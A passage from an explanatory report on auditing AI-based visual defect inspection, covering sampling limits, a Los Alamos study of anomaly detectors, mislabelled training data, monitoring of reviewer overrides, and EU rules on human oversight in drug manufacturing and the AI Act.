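A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with a model that misses half of all faults.

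The rule assumes that the audit finds every fault in the sample. If the auditor notices only 70% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n. People are worst at spotting faults when almost every part is sound, as in these audits, so auditors need plenty of time and preferably a magnifier or a better test. Auditing 3,000 items at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, or a little over an hour each working day for a month.

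If reviewers can clear the model's flags, the cleared parts need a separate sample. In the example where a reviewer checked only flagged parts, the reviewer cleared 455, which made up less than 5% of all the parts that passed but contained 9.5 of the 14.5 misses. A random sample of everything that passed would therefore include few of the parts most likely to be faulty.

Drug makers already audit in this way. After every container in a batch is inspected, people examine a random sample of the accepted ones by hand, and Posset and colleagues note that they may do so without a time limit. The limit for critical defects, such as those that could harm a patient, is zero. If the sample exceeds any limit, the whole batch goes through inspection again, and a second sample must meet tighter limits. The results from many batches also show whether the machine is getting worse.

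### Wrong labels and changed conditions at Los Alamos

Samples from different months can count as one large sample only if nothing has changed in between. A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which produces small numbers of specialised parts for national security, shows how much a change can matter. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors on BowTie, a set of pictures of shiny metal parts with defects such as gouges, nicks and embedded particles. None of the detectors was a VLM, and each learned from pictures labelled "good".

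The pictures fell into three groups with different colouring. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for faulty pictures and one for sound ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Dinomaly | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| PatchCore | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| CFlow | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

No detector was best everywhere. Converting the pictures to greyscale lowered CFlow's score from 0.86 to 0.42 in group 1 but raised it from 0.17 to 0.73 in group 2. A factory that chose CFlow after a trial on the original group 1 pictures would have seen its score fall from 0.86 to 0.17 on those in group 2.

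Some of this instability is probably chance, because the test set for group 2 had only ten faulty pictures and 39 sound ones. CFlow's 0.17 is the score a detector would get by flagging all 49 as faulty. CFlow may have ranked the pictures reasonably well and failed only because its threshold was wrong, which would be much easier to fix than if it couldn't distinguish faulty pictures from sound ones.

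Szklarzewski and colleagues suspected that poor data was also hurting the detectors' performance. They ran each detector on the "good" pictures it had learned from, and selected every picture that at least six of the 19 detectors flagged as a candidate for an expert to re-examine. They did not relabel these pictures, so it isn't known how many show a fault.

Retraining without the marked pictures had mixed results. For the ten detectors that did best on group 1 after retraining, 17 of the 30 scores went up and 13 went down. PatchCore's score rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in group 2 but fell from 0.82 to 0.72 in group 3. Some of the marked pictures may have shown good parts that looked unusual, and a detector needs those to learn what is normal. Agreement among detectors is therefore a good reason to ask an expert to check a picture, but not to delete it automatically.

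Wrong labels can distort a test of human review as well. Suppose experts recheck the 12 "spoiled" verdicts in the worked example and find that the reviewers were right about five of them. The count becomes 35 corrected and seven spoiled. But rechecking only those 12 can only improve the reviewers' results, so the experts should also recheck the 30 corrections and a random sample of the other items, without knowing which group each item came from.

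Once the line is running, a shift in how often reviewers change verdicts can warn of a problem. In the example, they changed 42 of 1,000. If that rises to 80, the lamp may be failing, a supplier may have changed the metal finish, or the reviewers may have become stricter. If it falls to nearly zero, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The factory needs to compare a sample with the reference standard to find out which.

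Reviewers may not notice such a change. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a drug company that used AI to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A later review of several months' results found that the AI had never rated an incident at one site above medium risk, although some deserved a high rating. The AI had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were missing. Nobody could have seen that pattern by checking one incident at a time. People testing review on an inspection line should likewise compare results by camera, shift and product.

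At Los Alamos, inspectors used to look at pictures in one program and record their decisions in a spreadsheet. New software shows them a heatmap and a suggested outline of each possible defect, which they can accept, reject or redraw. They then make the final decision on the whole picture, and the software stores their decisions for later training. Szklarzewski and colleagues have not yet measured whether the software makes inspection faster or more consistent, and they did not test whether the inspectors' review improves on the detector.

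### Rules that require a person

For some uses, the law may determine whether a person or the model decides before anyone runs a test. The draft Annex 22 covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity in drug manufacturing. It rules out generative AI and large language models for these critical uses, and therefore VLMs that write their answers, even if a person reviews the output. In less critical work, qualified staff must always take responsibility for checking that the model's output is suitable, however accurate the model is.

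The draft in the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* allows models that always give the same output for the same input and don't keep learning during use. It calls for human review "when necessary" rather than for every such model. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company has to know how accurate its inspectors are now.

A company may also test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the decision. It must then monitor that person's training and consistency, and may need to have every output reviewed. But a company that has cut back its testing may not know how many errors the model makes or how many the reviewer catches.

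Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and may change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments, and in February it expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. Many commenters wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). The agency held a workshop on this in the summer. It asked experts how much human oversight generative AI would still need with other safeguards in place, and whether any critical decisions should remain off limits, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*.

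Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their output and stop them. The article does not require a person to check every verdict. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), EU lawmakers agreed in May that these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponing the duties came into force on 27 July 2026.

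Article 14 probably doesn't cover most factory inspection. Looking for scratches on casings is not a listed use, and the inspection system isn't normally a component of the product it inspects. Under the May agreement, AI that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk, as long as its failure would not endanger health or safety. The agreement also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, although the Commission can add AI requirements through the EU's machinery rules. Article 14 is more likely to apply to a model that decides whether a damaged gas pipe can stay in service than to one that sorts casings.
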